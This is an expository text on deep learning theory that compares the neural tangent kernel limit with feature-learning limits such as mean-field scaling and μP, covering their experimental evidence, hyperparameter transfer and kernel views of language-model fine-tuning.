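If kernels are this inefficient, it is surprising that they do so well on images. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) explained that image labels depend mostly on coarse, low-frequency patterns, which also account for most of the variation between images. A kernel is therefore sensitive to the directions that matter for the labels without having to learn them.

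In their model, the target depends on $d_0$ of the $d$ input directions, and the inputs vary $r$ times as much along these directions as along the others. The difficulty for a kernel depends on an effective dimension,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max\left(d_0,\; d/r^2\right)$$

With $d = 1{,}000$, $d_0 = 10$ and $r = 1$, the effective dimension is 1,000, and a kernel needs more than about a million examples to learn a quadratic function. With $r = 10$, the effective dimension is 10, and a few hundred examples may be enough.

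To test this, they added high-frequency noise to the training and test images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Without the noise, a two-layer network and the kernel methods had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernel methods' accuracy fell quickly and the network's fell much more slowly. How much the limit loses by leaving out feature learning therefore depends on the task.

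*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the claim that the kernel regime has no features. It defines features that reflect correlations between data points and change during training even in the infinite-width limit. This fits the earlier observation by Jacot and colleagues that tiny movements of many neurons matter collectively. Whether the kernel regime learns features therefore depends on how features are defined. The new definition doesn't help a fixed kernel learn a ReLU neuron, though, because the lower bounds depend only on the kernel's predictions.

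### Where infinite networks are more accurate

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found that whether infinite-width kernels perform worse than real networks depends on the architecture. Critics had often assumed that they do. The researchers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, first with a small learning rate that should keep them close to the kernel, and then with common changes that move them away from it: a larger learning rate, a penalty on large weights and early stopping. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

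| Architecture | One network, small learning rate | One network, with the changes | 64 networks averaged, small learning rate | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61 | 77 | 71 | 67 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 81 | 82 | 85 | 77 |

For fully connected networks, the kernel beat a single network by 12 points. The usual training tricks did not close the gap, but averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts did. The single networks therefore did worse mainly because their predictions varied from one start to another, a finite-size effect that the infinite network lacks. In this case, the limit describes the average of the networks well but overstates the performance of any single one.

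Convolutional networks with pooling beat the kernel even when trained with a small learning rate. Without pooling, the network was less accurate than the kernel at first, but beat it by more than 10 points after the changes. Preprocessing that partly removed the correlations between pixels raised the accuracy of the kernel with pooling to 83 per cent, within a point or two of the network's.

Lee and colleagues also tested the kernel for an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns. It usually did slightly better than the neural tangent kernel, which describes a network in which every layer learns. On these tasks, training the hidden layers therefore brought no benefit in the infinite-width limit. Convolutional networks of ordinary width, however, clearly gained something that neither kernel captured.

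### How fast errors fall with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can be misleading, because the ranking may change with more data or different training settings. Vyas and colleagues therefore measured how the test error falls as the number of training examples $m$ grows. In many cases the error is close to a power law, $a\,m^{-\beta}$, where a larger exponent $\beta$ means that the error falls faster as data is added.

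They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic but realistic images. The exponent was 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel. The finite network's kernel at random initialization did worse still, at 0.185. All three used the same optimizer and settings, so their results would match if the network were wide enough.

| | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
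|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Kernel at the random start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

A gap in exponents is a more serious problem for the theory than a gap in accuracy. If the kernel always made a third more errors than the network, one could multiply the kernel's error by a constant and still use it to forecast how more data would affect the network. If the exponents differ, no single constant works, because the ratio between the two errors changes with the amount of data. For example, if the network and the infinite-width kernel had the same error with 1,000 examples, the kernel's error would be 1.9 times the network's at a million examples, and the kernel would need about 21 million examples to match the network's error at a million.

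The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed its width to 16 or 1,024 channels, removed momentum from the optimizer, or trained on the whole dataset at each step. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its original value lowered the exponent to 0.262, about halfway to the kernel's, so large steps account for part of the difference.

Using a kernel from a trained network did not remove the gap either. A kernel taken from a network trained on 64,000 images had an exponent of only 0.097 when fitted to varying amounts of data, although its error started lower. To match the network, the kernel itself has to keep improving as the dataset grows.

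These exponents come from two-class image problems over a limited range of dataset sizes, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that every task behaves this way. In practice, the number of examples is usually much larger than the width. The limit theorem does not cover this case, and Vyas and colleagues propose it as the one theorists should try to understand.

### Which uses of the theory survive

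The evidence rules out using the kernel limit to forecast how a convolutional network will improve with more data. It also counts against designing algorithms on the assumption that practical networks are lazy, as with the exploration formula. The limit remains useful for predicting the outputs of wide networks trained gently on small datasets and the average accuracy of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

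The kernel limit explains some behaviors of trained networks better than others. Misiakiewicz and Montanari credit linearized networks with showing how a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses the kernel to explain why lazy networks learn smooth functions more easily than rapidly varying ones. Neither explanation requires features to change, but both still need to be checked against real networks, which may behave this way for a different reason. The kernel cannot explain why trained networks need so much less data than it does on some tasks, because according to both the experiments and the lower bounds, that advantage comes from changes in the features, which the limit removes.

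The claim that the limit's performance predictions are wrong is therefore too broad, and the claim about width doesn't address the main problem. The objection about features is the most damaging of the three, because even a network wide enough for every theorem to apply would learn less well on tasks where features matter.

### What theorists did next

In 2020, Lee and colleagues still called wide networks the most promising direction for the theory of deep learning. Many theorists kept the infinite width but changed the scaling. Misiakiewicz and Montanari devote the last chapter of their lectures on linearized networks to reasons to "stop being lazy", and stress that other infinite-width limits exist and can outperform the lazy ones. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* also turns to the mean-field limit for networks that learn features.

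Others, including Roberts and Yaida, kept the standard scaling and calculated finite-width corrections. Vyas and colleagues doubted that these corrections would be enough. They found that the higher-order quantities that are constant in the first-order theory change considerably in networks of practical size.

Later work also blurred the division between lazy and feature-learning networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a theory of infinitely wide networks in which adjusting a parameter moves the network smoothly from one regime to the other. It also discusses a result on two-layer linear networks in which the equations for each training step contain both kinds of behaviour. This suggests classifying each direction in which a network learns, instead of the whole network, since some directions may stay close to the fixed kernel while others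 develop new features.

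## Replacing the kernel limit with one in which features are learned

Many theorists who gave up the kernel limit kept the infinite width and changed the scaling, because the limit's $1/\sqrt{n}$ multiplier, rather than width itself, prevents feature learning.

### Letting each neuron move

The mean-field scaling replaces the multiplier $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $1/n$ and raises the learning rate from $\eta$ to $\eta n$:

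$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

The slope of $f$ with respect to each weight now contains a factor of $1/n$. A gradient step on an example $(x, y)$ multiplies this slope by $\eta n$, so the factors of $n$ cancel:

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(f(x)-y)\,a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x$$

Each weight therefore moves by an amount of order one at any width. At $n = 10{,}000$, a weight moves by about 1 instead of 0.01, but this still shifts the output by only about 0.0001 because the slope is smaller. The shifts from all the neurons add up to about 1, as before.

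The kernel, multiplied by the new learning rate, is the same average over neurons as before, so training starts with the same kernel under both scalings. But each term in this average now changes by an amount of order one during training, and so does the average.

A linear network with one input shows the difference exactly. Let $\sigma(u) = u$ and train on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ with very small steps, starting from an output of zero. The kernel is the average of $a_i^2 + w_i^2$, which starts at 2 in a wide network. Solving the training equations gives

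$$K = 2\sqrt{1+f^2} \;\;\text{(mean-field)}, \qquad K = 2\sqrt{1+f^2/n} \;\;\text{(standard)}$$

When the output reaches 1, the mean-field kernel has grown by 41 per cent at any width, while the standard kernel has grown by 0.005 per cent at $n = 10{,}000$. Each input weight has gone from $w_i$ to about $1.10w_i + 0.46a_i$ in the mean-field network, and to about $w_i + 0.005a_i$ in a standard network of that width.

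The smaller multiplier also shrinks the network's output before training from order one to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an infinitely wide mean-field network starts with an output of zero for every input.

### A distribution of neurons

Simon and colleagues credit this scaling to work on two-layer networks by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and by Chizat and Bach, all of whom published on it in 2018. Since the output is an average over neurons, it depends in the limit only on the distribution $\rho$ of their weights:

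$$f(x) = \int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\rho(a,w)$$

Training changes this distribution. Removing one neuron hardly changes the network's output, but the output determines how every neuron's weights change, much as the average spin determines how each spin behaves in the mean-field theory of magnets.

Dmitry and Lauren illustrated this in *Mean field sequence* with a wide two-layer network that had two inputs. After training, a plot of its neurons' weights looked like a clover leaf. They then trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each responding only to the fixed output of the trained network. Together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf and had a very similar loss.

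The theory has also explained an algorithm that networks learn. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network trained on modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and found that it used trigonometry. Dmitry and Lauren say that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel later derived a closely related trigonometric method from mean-field theory. Rubin and colleagues also predicted the distribution of the weights and the share of the data at which the network switches from memorizing to generalizing. Their results are for Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. In the known kernel limits, networks only memorize this task.

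### Two kinds of infinite network

Deep networks allow more choices, because each layer can have its own scaling. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified all schemes in which the layer multipliers, the sizes of the initial weights and the learning rate are powers of $n$. They excluded those in which the activations or outputs grow without bound as the network widens, and those in which training never changes the network's function.

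In each of the remaining schemes, training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by about $n^{-r}$, where the exponent $r$ depends on the scheme. The infinite network learns features if $r = 0$ and is a kernel method if $r$ is positive. The standard kernel scaling has $r = 1/2$, and the mean-field scaling has $r = 0$.

This sharp division holds only for the limits. A scheme with $r = 0.01$ has a kernel limit, but $n^{-0.01}$ is still 0.91 at a width of 10,000 and falls to 0.1 only at a width of $10^{100}$. Finite networks with this scaling would therefore learn features at any feasible width.

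The default scheme in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, also has a kernel limit. With a constant learning rate, the network's outputs grow without bound as its width $n$ increases, even after a single training step. Shrinking the learning rate as $1/n$ prevents this but freezes the features in the limit. Ordinary finite networks that use this scheme do learn features, so the kernel limit describes them poorly.

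Yang and Hu proved their classification for fully connected networks with a $\tanh$ activation or a smooth version of the ReLU, and for a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows. Some such restriction is necessary, because a two-layer linear network in which only the first layer is trained learns features and is also a kernel method. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to other architectures and to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight.

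### Extending the scaling to deep networks

Yang and Hu also proposed the maximal update parametrization, or μP, in which every layer learns as fast as it can without making the activations or outputs grow with width. The table compares μP, as given in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), with the standard scheme for a network with two hidden layers and $d$ inputs, trained by ordinary gradient descent.

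| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1/d$ | $1/d$ | $\eta$ | $\eta n$ |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Output | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ |

The weights between the two hidden layers behave differently from those in a two-layer network. Each starts at a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A neuron sums $n$ activations multiplied by these weights, and the sum is of order one because the terms have random signs. The gradient of the loss with respect to each weight is about $1/n$, because the output weights are of that size, so a gradient step changes each weight by about $1/n$. These changes are aligned with the activations, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling, and the neuron's input changes by about $n \times 1/n = 1$.

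At $n = 10{,}000$, a hidden weight of about 0.01 changes by about 0.0001, or 1 per cent, but the neuron's input can change by as much as its original value. So small relative changes in the weights of a deep network do not prove that it is training lazily.

*Tensor Programs V* makes a practical case for μP, and there is also a theoretical one. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that μP is the only stable scheme in this family that keeps the weight matrices and their updates at the right size for feature learning in every layer.

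Yang and Hu tested the infinite network on Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. The names of US cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit, but their representations stayed essentially random in the kernel limit. On word analogies, the feature-learning limit was more accurate than both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its accuracy as they got wider.

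### Copying a learning rate from a small model

If training behaves similarly at every large width, the best learning rate should also be similar. Developers could then find it on a small model and copy it to a large one. Yang and colleagues first checked this on fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the standard scheme, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

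They then tried language models. To find settings for BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, they tested 256 combinations on a model with 13 million. The whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Copying the best combination to BERT-large reduced its test loss from 1.731, with the published settings, to 1.683. Without μP, copying settings from the small model made training diverge.

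They reduced the width of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. With the copied settings, the large model outperformed the published version of the same size and was comparable to the one with 13 billion parameters.

The GPT-3 comparison does not isolate the effect of the settings. Yang and colleagues also retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with its original settings and got a validation loss of 2.03, compared with 1.98 for their own model. But the retrained model mistakenly used a different attention mechanism. Their model also used higher numerical precision, because it had often diverged at lower precision.

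Some settings do not transfer. The best amount of regularization, such as dropout or weight decay, depends on the size of both the dataset and the model. The best initial weight size transferred well across widths but not across depths.

### Why copying works at modest width

The theory behind μP is asymptotic, so it does not explain why a width of 256 is enough. Yang and colleagues also point out that if a model of width 256 were close to the limit in every respect, a model of width 4,096 would perform no better, and there would be no reason to train it. Copying the learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful only because the best learning rate settles at a smaller width than the loss does.

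Part of the answer may be that the loss is nearly flat around the best learning rate. Suppose that $u$ is the logarithm of the learning rate, measured from its best value at infinite width, and that the loss at width $n$ is

$$L_n(u) = L_\infty + u^2 + \frac{C + Du}{n}$$

The best $u$ is then $-D/2n$, and using it in the infinite network raises the loss by $D^2/4n^2$. With $C = D = 50$ and $n = 256$, the narrow network's lowest loss is about 0.19 above the infinite network's, but using the narrow network's best learning rate in the infinite network raises the loss there by only about 0.01.

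This example assumes that $D$ is not much larger than $C$, and a full explanation would have to derive that assumption. Simon and colleagues describe progress by Noci and colleagues (2024), Ghosh and colleagues (2025), and Hayou (2025). These papers give evidence that a few spectral statistics stabilize quickly as μP networks get wider and approximately determine the best settings.

The usable learning rate depends partly on the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. If narrow and wide networks have the same sharpness, training can therefore be stable at similar learning rates even if their losses differ. Simon and colleagues still concluded in April 2026 that the theory does not fully account for how well transfer works.

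### Comparing networks of different widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether μP networks of realistic widths behave like infinite ones. They mostly trained on fresh data so that the networks could not memorize repeated examples. The table gives the approximate width at which the loss curves nearly matched those of wider networks.

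| Dataset | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | Four passes, with altered copies of the images | 512 |
| WikiText-103, encyclopedia text | One pass | 4,000 |

Networks of these widths are common. The largest GPT-3 model, for example, has a width of 12,288. The wide networks' predictions also agreed on individual test examples, and their hidden representations and sharpness were similar. Networks with the kernel scaling were not consistent across widths in this way.

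These results fit the transfer experiments. A width of 256 is far below the 4,000 at which the loss curves agreed, so a language model that narrow should have a higher loss than a wide one, even though its best learning rate is already about the same.

On ImageNet and text, the narrower networks eventually fell behind, and the narrower the network, the sooner this happened. Matching the limit therefore requires more width the longer the networks train. Some of the gap comes from random variation between starting weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes that part. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, especially on harder tasks. Vyas and colleagues call this remaining error the bias of narrower width. It was largely absent in the fully connected networks that Lee and colleagues trained near the kernel regime, where averaging 64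 networks closed the gap to the infinite kernel.

The results also changed when the networks trained many times on the same 200,000 images. Their training losses did not converge even at the largest widths, though their test performance did.

These experiments used the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one, which could hide slow convergence. If the distance from the limit shrank as $n^{-0.1}$, doubling the width would reduce that distance by only 7 per cent, and halving it would take a network about a thousand times wider. Agreement between neighbouring widths is therefore good evidence about networks of similar size but weaker evidence about the limit.

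### The Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues propose the name Discretization Hypothesis for the belief that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They compare this to solving an equation for a continuous process, such as heat flow, by dividing space and time into small steps. Smaller steps make the solution more accurate, and more width and depth might similarly make a network a closer approximation to the infinite one.

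They acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. If the hypothesis is right, being finite usually makes a network perform worse but saves data, time, memory and computation. They say that evidence of a general benefit that only finite size can provide would refute the hypothesis.

Some experiments support the feature-learning limit. Yang and colleagues trained four-layer language models with widths from 256 to 32,768, using the same settings for all. Wider models matched or outperformed narrower ones throughout training, except for a brief period that was probably noise, since they trained each width only once.

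The convolutional networks that did best at an intermediate width under the kernel scaling do not refute the hypothesis, because changing the scaling also preserves feature learning and does not require a narrow network. Similarly, a wide network may do worse than a narrow one when it overfits repeated data, but regularization or early stopping might also prevent the overfitting.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because it requires that nothing else can provide the benefit, so a critic would have to rule out every alternative. The hypothesis is also incomplete until someone specifies which infinite network the finite ones approximate. In a very deep residual network, for example, one can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root. Simon and colleagues report that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in these two limits, and that it is not yet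 clear which limit matters more.

### What an infinitely wide network can learn

An infinite network might learn tasks that no network of reasonable size could, which would make it a misleading model of real networks. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, ruled this out for one kind of learning.

In this setting, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, so there are $2^d$ possible inputs. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$. When $d = 100$, $d^3$ is a million, while $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$.

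The learning is Bayesian. Instead of using gradient descent, the learner picks a network at random, with the probability of each setting of the weights $\theta$ proportional to

$$e^{-n\beta\hat L(\theta)}\,\pi(\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the prior distribution of the weights, $\hat L$ is the training error and $\beta$ controls how strongly errors count against a network. For a fixed depth and a family of targets, one for each $d$, the theorem shows that three statements are equivalent:

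- The infinitely wide learner reaches a vanishing error from polynomially many examples.
- A learner of some polynomial width does so too.
- Some network with polynomial width and polynomially large weights computes the target with vanishing error.

The proof connects these statements through the reduced entropy, which measures how unlikely a random network is to be accurate:

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\ln P(\text{error} \le \varepsilon)$$

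for large $n$. If $s = 2$, a random network of width 1,000 has a probability of about $e^{-2000}$ of being accurate enough. Each of the three statements holds exactly when $s$ is polynomial in $d$.

Vaintrob and Hänni show that a small accurate network implies a small $s$ by cloning the network. They replace each of its $W$ neurons with many copies and rescale the hidden weights, so that a much wider network computes the same function. A random wide network only has to match the average weights between groups of copies, and the rest of its weights can stay random. How tightly each neuron is constrained therefore depends on $W$ and $d$ but not on the width of the larger network.

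The proof of the opposite direction samples a limited number of neurons from the infinite network. Averages over $n_0$ neurons normally have an error of about $1/\sqrt{n_0}$, but here the distribution of neurons depends on the data, possibly in a huge number of weak directions. The proof therefore separates the directions in which a layer's activations vary most from the rest. The variances add up to at most 1, so at most 100 directions can each have a variance of 0.01 or more. It preserves these directions and replaces the others with fresh random noise, which barely changes the output. The resulting small network closely agrees with the infinite one on all $2^d$ inputs.

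Kernel limits do not have this property. A small network can easily compute the parity of a set of inputs, which depends on whether an even or odd number of them are $-1$, but kernel methods can require more than polynomially many examples to learn it.

Parity also shows why the Bayesian assumption matters. The parity of 50 inputs is uncorrelated with any function of only 49 of them, so gradient descent usually gets almost no signal about which inputs to use. The Bayesian formula gives accurate networks more weight, so the learner doesn't have to find one step by step. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms find the Bayesian solution.

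The theorem also gives weak guarantees for deep networks, because the powers in its bounds grow with depth. If a bound were $d^{2L}$ for a network of depth $L$, then with $d = 100$ it would be $10^{12}$ at depth 3 and $10^{40}$ at depth 10. The equivalence therefore establishes which tasks are learnable from polynomially many examples, but not how many examples a particular network needs. The theorem requires a bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU, and does not cover widths between polynomial and infinite, which a companion paper addresses.

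### Which checks the new limit passes

In the feature-learning limit, the infinite system learns features, which is the behaviour researchers want to explain, so it passes the check that the kernel limit fails most clearly. The amount of feature learning also approaches a nonzero value as networks get wider, as the kernel's 41 per cent growth in the linear example shows.

The finite-size correction varies with the task and the length of training. It was small for image networks of ordinary width, but in the text experiment it was small only at a width of about 4,000, and that was for a single pass through roughly 100 million words. The correction grows during training, and modern language models train on trillions of tokens, so this result does not show that the correction is small for them.

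It is less clear which omitted details matter. The classification covers more architectures and optimizers than most limit results do. It shows that each of these architectures and optimizers has a feature-learning limit, but not that the limits make the same predictions. It also does not identify which properties of natural data a simpler model could leave out.

The usual feature-learning limit fails the check on which quantities grow together because, like the kernel limit, it keeps depth and the number of training steps fixed while width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues think that a joint limit of model size and data is probably necessary to explain both scaling laws and the transfer of learning rates.

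Dmitry and Lauren reject the question of whether real models are in the mean-field or the kernel regime, because the theorems that separate the two require widths far larger than the amount of training data, and no real model is that wide. They suggest asking instead which infinite network best describes a particular task or mechanism. By that standard, recognizing handwritten digits looks more like a kernel method, while the trigonometric method for modular addition belongs to the mean-field limit.

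## Judging the claim that kernel theory was a stepping stone

The kernel limit describes ordinary training poorly, but many theorists still defend the work on it as a stepping stone. Their defence contains three separate claims: that the kernel regime is a useful solvable case, that it explains some behaviour of real networks, and that it led to better theory. The last claim is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how research from 2018 to 2022 would have gone without the kernel papers.

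Simon and colleagues make the broadest case of this kind. They argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. Their evidence comes from solvable models, informative limits, simple empirical laws, theories of settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that very different networks share. They want the theory to predict aggregate quantities such as averages, not individual weights. Their argument uses the kernel regime both as a solvable model and as a limit. Simon's co-author Arthur Jacot helped introduce the neural tangent kernel, yet they conclude that its limit is probably not the right one to study. So they must think that a limit can be worth solving even if it describes real networks incorrectly.

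### A solvable case to compare with

Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of learning to the harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring whose force is proportional to the mass's displacement. Physicists use it constantly because almost any system behaves like one when displaced slightly from a stable resting point. A pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side takes only 0.8 per cent longer per swing than the oscillator formula predicts, but one that swings 90 degrees takes 18 per cent longer.

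Linearizing a network is the same mathematical step as approximating a physical system as a harmonic oscillator, since it keeps only the first-order effect of moving the weights. But the oscillator is useful because many real systems stay close to their resting points, whereas networks trained from random weights often move far from those weights. The comparison is a reason to study the kernel regime as an exercise, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks are nearly in it.

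Misiakiewicz and Montanari accept that there are important gaps between networks and linear models, but think we can still learn useful lessons from the linear models. One is about which solution gradient descent reaches when many fit the data. Suppose two parameters start at zero and are trained to add up to 1. With equal learning rates, both end at 0.5. If the second has a learning rate four times as large, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. The training algorithm's settings therefore determine which solution it reaches, even when no penalty is added to the loss.

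The solvable case also gives precise answers about size. For a linearized two-layer network with $n$ neurons, $d$ inputs and $m$ training examples, Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe a theorem in which the gap between its test error and that of the infinite-width kernel is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{nd}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The number of parameters therefore has to exceed the number of examples, but the number of neurons does not. With 1,000 neurons, 3,072 inputs and 50,000 examples, the square root is about 0.13. The theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and it does not cover the separate question of whether a real network stays close to its linearization.

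Deep linear networks were another solvable case besides the kernel regime. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had solved an important case of them by 2014. These networks are linear in the data and nonlinear in the weights, while kernel models are the reverse. Simon and colleagues call the two the main workhorses of the theory, and say that no general solvable model yet combines both kinds of nonlinearity. The kernel regime added a solvable account of how networks learn nonlinear functions.

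### Which functions a kernel learns first

In the kernel regime, the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For a fully connected network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the eigenvectors correspond roughly to polynomials of increasing degree. If the number of examples $m$ is large enough, the matrix has about $d$ eigenvalues of order $m/d$ for linear functions and about $d^2/2$ of order $m/d^2$ for quadratic ones. With $d = 100$, the network therefore learns a linear pattern about 100 times faster than a quadratic one. Researchers call this preference for simple functions spectral bias.

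The eigenvalues also predict how the test error falls with more data. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived formulas for this, as did several other groups. If the labels contain no noise and the regression has no penalty, one first finds the number $\lambda_\star$ that satisfies

$$m = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\lambda_\star}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\lambda_\star}$$

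where $\lambda_k$ is now the eigenvalue of pattern $k$ for the whole data distribution, with no factor of $m$. This is the equation that Cheng and Montanari use for ridge regression, with the penalty set to zero. On average, the kernel learns a share $s_k$ of pattern $k$. If $c_k$ is the size of that pattern in the target, the expected error is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k c_k^2\,(1-s_k)^2}{1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_k s_k^2}$$

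One example is a kernel with one constant pattern of eigenvalue 1, 100 linear patterns of eigenvalue 1/100, 5,000 quadratic patterns of eigenvalue 1/10,000, and in general $100^k/k!$ patterns of eigenvalue $100^{-k}$ at degree $k$. The last column gives the error for a target with variance 1, half of it from linear patterns and half from quadratic ones.

| Examples | Linear share learned | Quadratic share learned | Cubic share learned | Error |
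|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 3% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 99.98% | 98% | 38% | 0.0002 |

At 1,000 examples the kernel has learned almost all of the linear half, and the error comes mostly from the quadratic half. The patterns it would need more data to learn together act like a ridge penalty, even though the regression has none. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this self-induced regularization. It helps explain why a kernel can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. The kernel fits much of the noise with a huge number of high-degree patterns, which have little effect on predictions for new inputs.

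Real data often have eigenvalues that fall gradually instead of in steps. If they follow a power law, the kernel learns roughly the first $m$ patterns from $m$ examples. If the squared sizes $c_k^2$ also fall as $k^{-b}$, but not too steeply, the remaining error falls as $m^{-(b-1)}$. With $b = 1.2$, halving the error takes 32 times as much data. This is a possible mechanism for scaling laws, but Simon and colleagues say no theory yet reliably predicts the exponents of realistic networks. For convolutional networks on images, Vyas and colleagues had already found that the kernel's exponent was too small.

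Trained networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The kernel could explain this, but deep linear networks also learn in stages, starting with the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs, and their kernel changes as they train. The same order of learning can therefore have at least two causes. Crediting the kernel would require showing that the kernel's eigenvalues predict when a real network learns each pattern.

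### Fine-tuning a language model

The best case for kernel behaviour in modern networks is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a new purpose. The weights start in a good position, so they may not need to move far. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class and RoBERTa-base, a language model with over 100 million parameters.

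They turned each task into filling in a blank, which the model had learned to do in its original training. After a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They then used the model's gradients to build a kernel. Kernel regression was about as accurate as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of them fine-tuning consistently behaved like a kernel method. With 64 examples per class, the kernel classified 89.2 per cent of one set of film reviews correctly, compared with 89.7 per cent for fine-tuning. When sorting questions by type, its accuracy was only 77.8 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for fine-tuning.

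Without the added words, or prompt, the kernel was up to 16 points less accurate than fine-tuning on some tasks, but with them it was only about 3 points less accurate. The theory suggests why. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning becomes kernel-like as width grows if the prompted model comes ever closer to solving the task before fine-tuning. The prompt for the question task was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task.

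The kernel also helps to explain why LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, works. LoRA keeps each weight matrix fixed and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. At the start of training, this replaces the full gradient with a random projection of it. The kernel consists of inner products of gradients, and random projections to enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products. LoRA can therefore train far fewer parameters while leaving the kernel almost unchanged.

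But the tests for kernel behaviour were generous. Malladi and colleagues counted a task as linear if the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They counted its features as fixed if the kernel's average relative change was below 2, although a kernel entry that doubles has a relative change of only 1. They chose these thresholds by hand and advised readers to look at the detailed results.

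Later checks give a mixed picture. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the original ones. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, their bound on this distance after time $t$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to $t$. The penalty brings the model closer to its linearization, but the bound on the difference between their outputs still grows with training time, and too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also found that, when the linear description works well, the kernel's eigenvalues correlate strongly with how well LoRA performs. Their results support near-linear fine-tuning as something that developers can encourage, rather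 than as a general fact.

The answer also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Linearization described the reinforcement-learning models well and the supervised ones poorly. The supervised result doesn't directly contradict Malladi and colleagues, who studied short classification tasks with few examples. The 2026 paper also links lazy training to difficulty in learning from hard problems, so near-linearity may be a weakness as well as a convenience.

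*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the course of training. The lines typically explained about 80 per cent of the variation under reinforcement learning and about 40 per cent under supervised fine-tuning. Straight paths are not enough to establish the kernel regime, because the model's output can depend nonlinearly on a weight that changes linearly over time. For example, if $w$ rises at a constant speed, $w^2$ still curves upwards.

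Researchers have also used linearization to explain task arithmetic, which combines skills by adding the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that this can work in models of images and text even outside the linear regime. Linearized models kept the skills more separate but were less accurate on single tasks.

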